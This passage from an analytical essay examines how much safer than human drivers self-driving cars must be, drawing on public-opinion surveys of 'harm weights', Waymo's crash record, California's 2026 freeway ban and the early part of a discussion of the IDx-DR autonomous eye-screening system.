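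That figure is weaker evidence about machines than it seems, because even fewer people would ride with a human driver who was only 10% safer than average. Self-driving cars were clearly less acceptable to people than human drivers only at higher levels of safety, when both avoided 75% or 90% of accidents. Shariff and colleagues attribute this gap to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs as well as a human or better.

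The median participant also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves higher wanted the car to be safer. This scale did not let anyone rate themselves worse than average, so 896 people in the second study answered in percentiles instead. They said what share of American drivers they were safer than, and what share the car or the human driver would have to be safer than. Most put themselves in the safest quarter, and participants again set a higher bar for the car than for the human driver. The instructions were muddled, though, because they explained what "10% safer" meant for a car, but participants then had to give its rank among drivers.

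The third study tested whether people who were more modest about their driving would demand less of self-driving cars. In May 2018, two months after the Uber crash in Tempe, 1,925 people took part online. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Half of them had first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. They rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower than the others rated theirs, and they demanded less of a human driver but not significantly less of a self-driving car.

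A lower opinion of their own driving did not lead people to demand less of the car. This counts against the idea that they merely want it to drive as well as they think they do.

### Why a percentile is not a harm weight

The formula for *w* requires a car's rate of harm. The 79% and 68% figures give its rank among drivers, and the same rank can correspond to very different rates, so these figures cannot be used in the formula.

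In the example used for the British benchmark, careful drivers cover 90% of the miles and kill 4.4 people per billion miles, against an average of 10 for all drivers. If everyone drives equally far, a car that kills 5 people per billion miles halves the average death rate but is safer than only the reckless 10% of drivers. To be safer than either 68% or 79% of drivers, a car would have to be safer than the careful ones, which implies a harm weight of at least 2.25.

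If drivers' death rates are spread evenly between 9 and 11 per billion miles, a car that is safer than 79% of drivers kills about 9.4 people per billion miles. That is only 6% fewer than average, so the harm weight is 1.06. The participants probably had no harm weight in mind, and if they did, nobody can tell which one without knowing how widely real drivers differ.

### The Dutch choice experiment

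Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, worked out the weight from people's choices. In the spring of 2018 they recruited 412 people near car parks in The Hague and Delft and asked them to imagine the Netherlands in 2045, with self-driving cars making up half the traffic. Each person made six choices, each time picking one of three government policy packages. The packages differed in four ways:

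- deaths a year caused by human-driven cars (250 to 400)
- deaths a year caused by technical failures of self-driving cars (50 to 200)
- deaths a year caused by deliberate misuse of self-driving cars, such as hacking (0 to 90)
- the reduction in average travel time (0 to 30%)

Travel time was there partly to discourage people from just adding up the deaths and picking the smallest total.

Suppose one package has 300 deaths from human-driven cars and 100 from technical failures, another has 350 and 50, and they are otherwise identical. Both have 400 deaths. Someone who prefers the second is treating a death from a technical failure as worse than a death caused by a driver. From many such choices, a statistical model can estimate how much worse. It gives each package a score,

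V = β × (H + w₁T + w₂M) + γR

where *H*, *T* and *M* are the deaths from human-driven cars, technical failures and misuse, w₁ and w₂ are the harm weights for technical failures and for misuse, and *R* is the percentage cut in travel time. The higher a package's score, the more likely people are to choose it. The researchers looked for the values of β, γ and the two weights that best fitted the choices.

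The estimates were 1.54 for technical failures (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 1.8) and 2.22 for misuse (roughly 1.9 to 2.6). People would trade some safety for shorter travel times, since a 10% cut in travel time made up for about 36 deaths a year from human-driven cars.

With a weight of 1.54, the fleet's 60 deaths count as about 92, which is fewer than the 100 caused by human drivers, so the fleet is acceptable. It would still be acceptable if hackers caused up to 11 of the 60 deaths. But the higher weight for misuse may have little to do with AI, because hacking a car to kill someone is murder, and most people think murder is worse than an accident. The experiment included no murders with human-driven cars, so it can't show whether the higher weight is due to AI or to murder.

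Before choosing, about half the participants saw the actual Dutch figures of 600 deaths a year from human-driven cars and none from self-driving ones. The others saw an expert's forecast for 2045, with fewer deaths from human-driven cars and between 80 and 170 from technical failures. In the second group, the weight for technical failures was 1.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the weight for misuse was 1.71. Huang and colleagues conclude that part of the extra weight arises because there are almost no such deaths yet, so each new one stands out.

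They also tested whether the weight fell steadily as the forecast number of deaths rose. The trend was not significant across all participants, but it became significant when they left out the 41% of the second group who said they had not considered the forecast. By those estimates, the extra weight on technical failures would vanish at about 100 such deaths a year. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because people who pay attention to forecasts may also differ from others in other ways.

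### The estimates of four to five times

Other researchers had found much higher weights. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed another 549 in South Korea. Participants said whether they could accept each of a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Half judged human driving and half judged self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risks that the same share of each group would accept. In South Korea, for example, half of those judging human driving accepted about 10 deaths per million people, while half of those judging self-driving cars accepted only 2.2.

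The Dutch study was modelled on a 2017 choice experiment by Overakker, which also gave high weights. The last column of the table shows how few people a fleet could kill under each estimate.

| Estimate | Deaths it concerns | Harm weight | Deaths must stay below (humans cause 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overakker | Software faults | about 4 | 25 |
| Overakker | Hacking | 5.5 | 18 |
| Liu and colleagues, China | All road deaths | 4.7 | 21 |
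| Liu and colleagues, South Korea | All road deaths | 5.5 | 18 |
| Huang and colleagues, actual figures | Technical failures | 1.54 | 65 |
| Huang and colleagues, actual figures | Misuse | 2.22 | 45 |
| Huang and colleagues, forecasts | Technical failures | 1.12 | 89 |
| Huang and colleagues, forecasts | Misuse | 1.71 | 59 |

The table does not show how far the answers in the Asian surveys were from actual road death rates. South Korea's rate was about eight times what half of the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents would accept. Taken literally, these answers imply that human driving should be banned. Respondents did not have to choose between human-driven and self-driving cars, so they may have given the level of risk they would like rather than the level they would settle for if the alternative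 were the roads as they are.

Liu and colleagues checked their result by telling 120 Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. These people found its risk about as acceptable as others had found the risk of an ordinary taxi. But the researchers did not test a taxi only two or three times as safe, so the check cannot show that people need self-driving taxis to be five times as safe.

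### When people blame the machine more

Someone could blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for each crash and still want it on the road because it crashes less. Blame therefore doesn't measure how safe people want self-driving cars to be, but it may help explain why they want a stricter bar.

In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), German participants judged crashes in which a car had to kill either its passenger or the pedestrians ahead. On a six-point scale, 360 people rated the human driver's actions at 3.64 on average and the machine's at 3.18. They rated the machine lower whichever choice it made, even when it killed one passenger to save five pedestrians, so the gap did not come from wanting it to choose differently. Among 755 new participants, the gap was 0.53 points, but it shrank to 0.28 when the car's software was named Alina.

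In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents. In five of them, including one where a child ran out from between parked cars, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver who had done the same thing. In the sixth, involving pedestrians near a stopped bus, they blamed the human more. The researchers suspected this was because a human driver should expect passengers who have just got off a bus to cross the road.

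They tested this with 200 more people by changing how predictable the danger was. In one pair of stories, a pedestrian steps into the road after either facing it and looking both ways or standing with his back to it. In another, one of two people on the pavement steps out during either a fierce quarrel or a pleasant chat. Participants blamed the machine more when there was little warning, presumably because they expected it to react faster, and blamed the human more when the signs were clear. The reversal was small and only just statistically significant, but it suggests that people blame whichever driver they think should have done better.

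That is a fairly reasonable way to judge, provided people know what the machines can do, but it doesn't support a single stricter bar for every situation. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on context. People blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, but for legal manoeuvres the difference depended on how acute the emergency was.

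### Opinion in cities with robotaxis

The Dutch experiment and the third American study took place within about two months of Elaine Herzberg's death, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car. They are evidence of attitudes in 2018, and opinion has since changed where the cars operate.

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll of 802 San Francisco voters by a local advocacy group, found that 67% supported letting self-driving cars carry passengers, up from 44% in September 2023. The most common reason supporters gave was that the cars were safer than human drivers. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a 2026 poll for the San Francisco Chronicle in which 42% of 1,077 voters called the cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively.

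People are more wary of robotaxis in places where Waymo doesn't operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those living where Waymo operates thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% of the rest. Even in Waymo's areas, 70% of parents would not let their children ride in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

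Riding in self-driving cars probably makes people more comfortable with them, but these comparisons exaggerate the effect because people who already like the idea are more likely to try a ride. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee trust. In a survey by a group that campaigns for stricter safety standards, only 36% of people in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the cars safe, according to FOX 4's *Poll*.

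None of these polls measured how much safer than human drivers people want the cars to be. The change in San Francisco fits the Dutch finding that the extra weight shrinks as the cars become normal, but a voter could instead support the cars because she thinks they are already five times as safe as human drivers.

### Whether the demand is a mistake

Some of the extra safety people demand of self-driving cars seems to be a mistake. Giving a car's software a woman's name doesn't make the car's behaviour more justifiable. A death caused by a software fault is no less bad because 100 other people died that way last year. The first deaths from a new technology might matter more than the six-hundredth death on the roads if they warned of more to come, but the Dutch participants already knew how many people would die under each package, so those deaths gave them no new information.

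Many people may also be mistaken about the facts. In a YouGov survey of Americans, *Driverless Cars poll results*, 34% thought that widespread use of self-driving cars would increase deaths and injuries, and 21% thought it would reduce them. A person who expects more deaths can oppose the cars even if she counts harm from AI and harm from humans equally (a harm weight of 1). If the cars are in fact safer, she needs better information rather than a stricter bar.

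Error does not fully explain these demands, though. Correcting people's opinion of their own driving barely changed how safe they wanted the car to be. Distrust is not always a mistake, either. Liu and colleagues told students in China and South Korea that a self-driving car was as safe as the average driver, but the students still found its risk less acceptable than a taxi driver's. Lower trust, but not fear, statistically accounted for the difference. The students may have doubted the safety claim and so allowed a margin for it being wrong.

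### Control and betrayal

People may also care about something death rates don't measure, such as control. Shariff and colleagues cite a review which found that people trust algorithms less when they have less control over them. But their own studies compared a self-driving car with a hired driver, and passengers don't steer in either case. Lack of control may help explain why people wanted even the human driver to be better than average. It doesn't explain well why they wanted the self-driving car to be better still, although a passenger can at least ask a human driver to slow down.

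Wanting control is also a better reason to decline a ride than to stop other people from taking one. In August 2025, 78% of Americans told YouGov they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 9% said they would choose a driverless one. Both groups can have what they want as long as both kinds of taxi are available. Pedestrians cannot opt out of the risk from self-driving cars, but they have no control over human drivers either.

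*Betrayal aversion* is a strong dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing but a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself.

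Whether the vaccine choice was a mistake depends on how common the disease is, because a vaccine's failure harms only people who then catch the disease. If everyone would catch it, the first vaccine leaves nearly twice as many people harmed. If fewer than 1 in 100 people would, the first vaccine is safer, assuming the disease and the side effect are equally bad.

Betrayal could matter morally, because a company that promises safety and then kills a customer has broken its word as well as caused a death. But a company could avoid breaking its word, without making its cars any safer, by saying openly that they will sometimes kill people. Shariff and colleagues recommend something close to this because they think promises to prevent 90% of deaths will make the public angrier when crashes happen. The argument also has little force for pedestrians, since the company may have promised them nothing.

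Other real concerns have even less to do with a safety bar. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons' greatest fear about the cars is job losses. Making the cars five times as safe would not protect taxi drivers' jobs. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable about the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

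### The moral authority of public opinion

The public might have a right to decide how safe self-driving cars must be, even if its view is mistaken. People have a claim to some say over the risks others impose on them, and a regulator acts on their behalf. If most citizens want self-driving cars to be five times as safe as human drivers, a regulator who accepts less may seem to be overruling the people she works for.

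Shariff and colleagues write that public attitudes "are, of course, not public policy", and they want governments to understand the public's biases without adopting them. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), an earlier comment by the same three researchers, urged legislators to resist public fears of unlikely dangers and, if they had to act, to offer "fear placebos", meaning visible, cheap gestures that calm people down. The proposal is uncomfortable for anyone who values consent, because a gesture that works only while people misunderstand it does not win their informed agreement.

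The surveys' limitations are a stronger reason not to treat their numbers as instructions. The harm weight for technical failures ranged from 1.1 to 4, depending on the method and on which figures people saw first. Public opinion cannot authorise a particular bar if a different introduction to the questionnaire would have produced another. The Dutch and Asian studies also used unrepresentative samples, and respondents had not heard the arguments on both sides and did not have to live with the result.

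The Dutch study comes closest to a vote, because its participants had to weigh deaths caused by machines against deaths caused by drivers, as a government does. They gave technical failures a weight of about 1.5, which would still allow the fleet that kills 60 onto the road. In most of the surveys that imply a much stricter bar, people were asked whether they would get into a self-driving car or accept a risk, but not how many deaths on human-driven roads they would accept to keep self-driving cars off the road.

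A legislature could still decide, after a proper debate, that self-driving cars must be five times as safe as human drivers, and a regulator would then have a duty to apply that standard. The standard would be legitimate but could still be wrong, just as a lawful speed limit can be too high or too low. The people whom human drivers would kill before self-driving cars met that standard are also members of the public, and nobody can identify them in advance to ask for their consent.

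Liu and colleagues call the level of acceptable risk "a political matter" and do not propose that regulators use their figures immediately. Public opinion is a firmer guide to how governments should oversee the cars than to how safe the cars must be. FOX 4 reported that between 80% and 83% of the people polled in the three Texan cities wanted companies to report every collision to the authorities. A government can require these reports without keeping safe cars off the road, and they would help people judge whether their distrust is deserved.

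## Waymo's crash record and what it takes to show that a machine is safer

Waymo's robotaxis may already be safe enough to satisfy the highest harm weight found in the surveys. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. On 11 November, California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) covers both the crash figures and the ban, which are compatible because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

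### Two ways to count crashes

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report their crashes to NHTSA. Waymo counts every reported crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car and whoever caused it. That makes about 182 crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Its figure for human drivers is 3.77. If injury crashes stand in for deaths, the largest harm weight the fleet satisfies is

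h / a = 3.77 / 0.67 ≈ 5.6

The human figure is partly an estimate. Waymo starts with police records from the counties where its cars operate and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city. It then adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. This raises the human rate by nearly half, and without it the harm weight would be about 3.8. Some correction is fair, because human drivers can settle a minor crash between themselves, while Waymo has to report it. But Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit every city.

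The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lowered the machines' crash count instead of raising the human one. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% met this test. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, which gives a harm weight of 3.2.

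The two weights differ mainly because they count different kinds of crash. Waymo's covers injuries, and the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged cars. When Teoh and colleagues looked at injury crashes alone, they found 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a ratio of 5.3. (In seven more Waymo crashes nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the ratio is about 3.5.)

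The table's last column gives the harm weight the fleet would satisfy if its true crash rate were at the high end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Comparison | Waymo crashes | Harm weight, best estimate | Harm weight, pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | about 182 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | about 3 | 19 | 6.6 |
| IIHS: crashes worth reporting to police | 64 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
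| IIHS: injury crashes | 14 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| IIHS: Austin only, crashes worth reporting | 2 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance. By June 2026, the cars had driven 21 million miles there, and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

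The studies agree less about San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the crowded city itself. Waymo's local benchmark is better for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced the drivers now on those streets. But the gap shows how much a company's reasonable choice of benchmark can change the result. The studies also rely on the same data about Waymo's cars, because the IIHS had to use the company's own mileage and crash reports. No other American company publishes enough mileage data for anyone to do a similar study.

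### Crashes that others cause, and empty cars

A harm weight above 1 is meant for harm that the machine causes, but both studies include crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. That is 0.2 per million miles. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so if one driver is mainly to blame for each crash, human drivers cause about 2.3 crashes per million miles. On this count, the fleet would satisfy a harm weight of about 11.

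That figure is rough, because the researchers had to judge blame from descriptions that the companies wrote. A car can also cause crashes without being blamed for them. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that brake so oddly that other drivers keep running into them. There is little sign of this in the IIHS data. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the difference could be chance.

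Empty cars are a more serious complication. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is inside. This is good evidence that the software avoids crashes, but driving empty also adds miles. If the cars drive 40% of their miles without a passenger, a robotaxi that replaces someone's own car drives about 1.7 times as many miles per trip, and the harm weight falls from 5.6 to 3.4. The weight does not fall if the robotaxi replaces an ordinary taxi that drives around empty just as much.

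### Why deaths are harder to judge

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs a long time to prove itself. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it has none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that

r < 3 / n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe. A stricter bar increases that distance proportionally, to 550 million miles with a harm weight of 2 and nearly 1.4 billion with a weight of 5.

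Waymo has now driven almost exactly the first of these distances, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving any company's self-driving cars between July 2021 and the end of 2024, but Waymo's cars were in at least two in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then struck the motorcyclist and drove off. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash.

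They still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. On ordinary streets in the four urban areas that the IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by June 2026. If they were in only two, that is encouraging, but the chance of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

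Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It points instead to a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software would not repeat fatal human mistakes, but not how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own, because the study included only crashes by human drivers.

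The 95% fall in crashes causing serious injury or death is better evidence, because it includes crashes caused by the software's errors. A fleet with so few serious crashes is unlikely to kill people as often as human drivers do. But the figure is based on only about three such crashes, so one bad month could change it substantially.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called it disingenuous for Waymo to suggest that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he thought it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. It now gives more than ten times as many rides. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March, so it drove about 50 million in the next three months. Koopman's arithmetic was right, but Waymo has grown so much that another 275 million miles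 would take around 16 months at that pace, rather than decades.

### Why a good record might not last

A regulator has to use a record of past driving to decide what the fleet may do next. Waymo changes its software often, and Koopman argued in 2026 that companies should start counting again after each major update. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, similarly told Sataua that the cars on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles.

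Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that it tests each new release before using it, and that researchers routinely combine different versions of a technology such as automatic braking. It also says that dividing the record into smaller pieces makes each one less informative. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. In three months the fleet drives about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes, 11 serious ones and one fatal one. Starting again every three months would leave plenty of evidence about injuries, and enough about serious injuries to notice if the cars became as dangerous as people. Koopman's advice is therefore sound for injuries. But if a regulator applied it to deaths, no fleet that kept improving could pass, because there would never be enough evidence to prove anything about them.

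None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where the company goes next. There is already a dispute about New York. According to Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, a report by Impact NYC found that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and hire cars but more crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Miller rejects the second finding. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more could change either side's figure a lot.

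The best argument for a margin is that a whole fleet can share a fault. Suppose a fleet kills 50 people in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a bad update raises the toll to 150. It kills 60 people a year on average. A regulator who has watched it for five years has a 59% chance of having seen only good years, and would then estimate the toll at 50 a year. Forecasts from a short record will therefore be too low more often than too high, which justifies a margin even for someone who gives machine-caused deaths no extra weight.

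Waymo's recalls show that such faults occur, although none has yet caused a disaster. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before it had retracted its stop arm. In May 2026 the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 that might enter a freeway construction zone and keep going. Human drivers can make any of these mistakes too, but thousands of them do not develop the same weakness overnight.

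When Waymo's cars share a fault, one update can correct them all, which isn't possible with human drivers. This is an advantage only if the update works. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining Waymo's repair for the school-bus fault in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it.

The school bus incidents also show that crash statistics leave out some dangerous driving. The Machine Record notes that Waymo reported no collisions, so a car driving past a bus while children crossed would not have raised its crash rate. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if its car may have contributed, because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. That makes the comparison fair, but neither side counts a badly placed car that causes another driver to swerve and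 hit someone else.

### What Waymo's defenders say

GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, welcomed the IIHS results in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Its head, Jonathan Adkins, said people had expected the cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He told the public to judge the cars on millions of miles of data, not on "a single viral video, isolated incident" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive).

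This advice is good for crashes on city streets, where the data exist. It helps less with roads that the data don't cover, or with a fault that rarely causes crashes but could cause a terrible one. A video can also be the first sign of a fault in every car, so it matters whether anyone then looks for more cases and counts them.

Waymo also cites RAND's finding that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. But Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reproduces an objection that compares the cars to a new cancer drug, whose maker could not escape the rules for clinical trials by arguing that the patients would have died anyway. The comparison is fair on testing, and pedestrians have a stronger complaint than patients because they never agreed to take part. But a drug that reduced serious harm by 80% compared with the existing treatment would normally win approval without having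 to be perfect. The analogy supports careful trials, with more access as the evidence grows, but not a permanently stricter bar.

Reimer went further, telling Sataua that the cars have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand. Taken literally, that means at least ten times as safe. A fleet's size alone does not change how safe each mile must be, because a bigger fleet will have more crashes, each of which may make the news, but will also prevent more crashes by human drivers. Size does make shared faults worse, since the same bad update would do a thousand times as much damage in 4.5 million cars as in 4,500. This is a reason to release updates to a few cars first and to be able to withdraw them quickly, which would protect people better than a lower average crash rate.

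### California's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that they drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, changed the software, and gradually resumed them from late July.

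The incursions continued, with eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped its freeway rides everywhere.

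Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. The DMV said it acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", as quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV also said, in a statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Later in November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It had already corrected how its cars respond to people directing traffic. It had no repair yet for closed lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways.

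This response looks like a double standard. A person who drove past the signs into a construction zone could expect a fine, and one who tried to pass a police roadblock could expect a harsher penalty, but no state would close its freeways to all other drivers.

The record looks different if the software counts as one driver. Because the same program drives every Waymo, one car's mistake in a construction zone is strong evidence about what the rest of the fleet will do, whereas one person's mistake is very little evidence about the next person. A fairer comparison is with one person who enters closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, after doing the same in the spring and promising to stop. A court would probably take away that person's licence. This comparison is still too harsh on Waymo, because no person drives nearly as far in 40 days as its fleet does. Police crash records also leave out human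 drivers who enter a closed lane and leave without hitting anything, so nobody can say whether people would have done this more or less than 11 times over the same distance.

The ban can be justified without knowing that, because it would lead to so few deaths. Suppose the fleet would have driven 4 million freeway miles a month, roughly a quarter of its total. If human drivers cover those miles instead and have the national average death rate, they will kill about 0.044 people a month, or one every two years. The cars were entering closed lanes about eight times a month. Even if they would otherwise never have killed anyone, stopping them saves lives on balance if more than about 1 in 190 of those incursions would have killed somebody. Nobody knows the true proportion, but 1 in 190 seems plausible for a car driving at speed among people on foot.

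This calculation gives a death caused by a Waymo the same weight as any other, so the ban was a precaution that doesn't depend on the idea that harm from machines is worse. It was also fairly narrow, since the cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, where the evidence in their favour is good. A ban on all driving would have been much harder to defend, because it would have returned those trips to human drivers, who have several times as many injury crashes.

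Central control of the fleet also allows milder measures than a ban. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes state rules adopted in April 2026 that let emergency officials tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. Road crews could similarly send companies the location of each closure. If this reliably kept cars out, the case for a ban would be much weaker, even if the software still could not recognise a line of cones.

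### How much evidence should be enough

A safety margin required because evidence is limited should shrink as evidence accumulates. Part of this can happen automatically if a regulator judges the fleet by the pessimistic end of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. In Austin in 2024, with two crashes on record, the regulator would have treated the fleet as 3.6 times as dangerous as it appeared. For injuries on city streets, with about 182 crashes on record, the same rule now adds only 16% to the estimate, but for deaths it still adds a great deal.

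The margin should therefore depend on the road and the type of harm. Waymo's record in Phoenix is a good reason to trust its cars on similar streets elsewhere, a weaker reason to trust them in snow, and hardly any reason to trust them in freeway construction zones. Confidence intervals account only for chance, so part of the margin should cover faults that have yet to appear. That part should shrink when a company has released many updates without a new fleet-wide fault, finds faults before outsiders do, and makes repairs that last. Waymo failed to keep its cars out of construction zones after the May repairs, which is a reason to keep the margin on freeways but little evidence about how the cars behave around pedestrians in the city.

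The regulator should also say in advance how much evidence would be enough. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The regulator could use the 3/*n* rule to set a number. The cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days, so about 110 days of similar driving without entering one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. Waymo is still testing on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel, who could collect that evidence and brake if the software failed again.

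## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

The person a medical AI system might harm is usually the patient it is meant to help, who may have no other care. By contrast, a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian who has never used one. One medical system, IDx-DR, checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. Another, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions in Utah. Doctors still review its renewals, but the plan is for most patients to get their medicine without that review.

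### Screening eyes without a specialist

More than 24,000 Americans lose their vision each year to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of patients get the recommended eye exams. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and software decides whether she needs to see a specialist.

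Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff ran the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.)

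*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. After discussions with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the researchers set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. In 2018, it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images.

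Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 238 of them have the disease, about the same share as in the trial.

| | Referred to a specialist | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 208 | 30 | 238 |
| Does not have it | 71 | 691 | 762 |
| Total | 279 | 721 | 1,000 |

About three-quarters of the people referred have the disease, as do about 4% of those cleared. Both shares depend on how common the disease is. If only 50 of the 1,000 had it, the same system would find 44 and miss 6, but it would also refer 88 people who didn't have it, so two-thirds of the referrals would be false alarms.

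Most of the people IDx-DR missed had milder disease. Of the 38 whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, it missed one.

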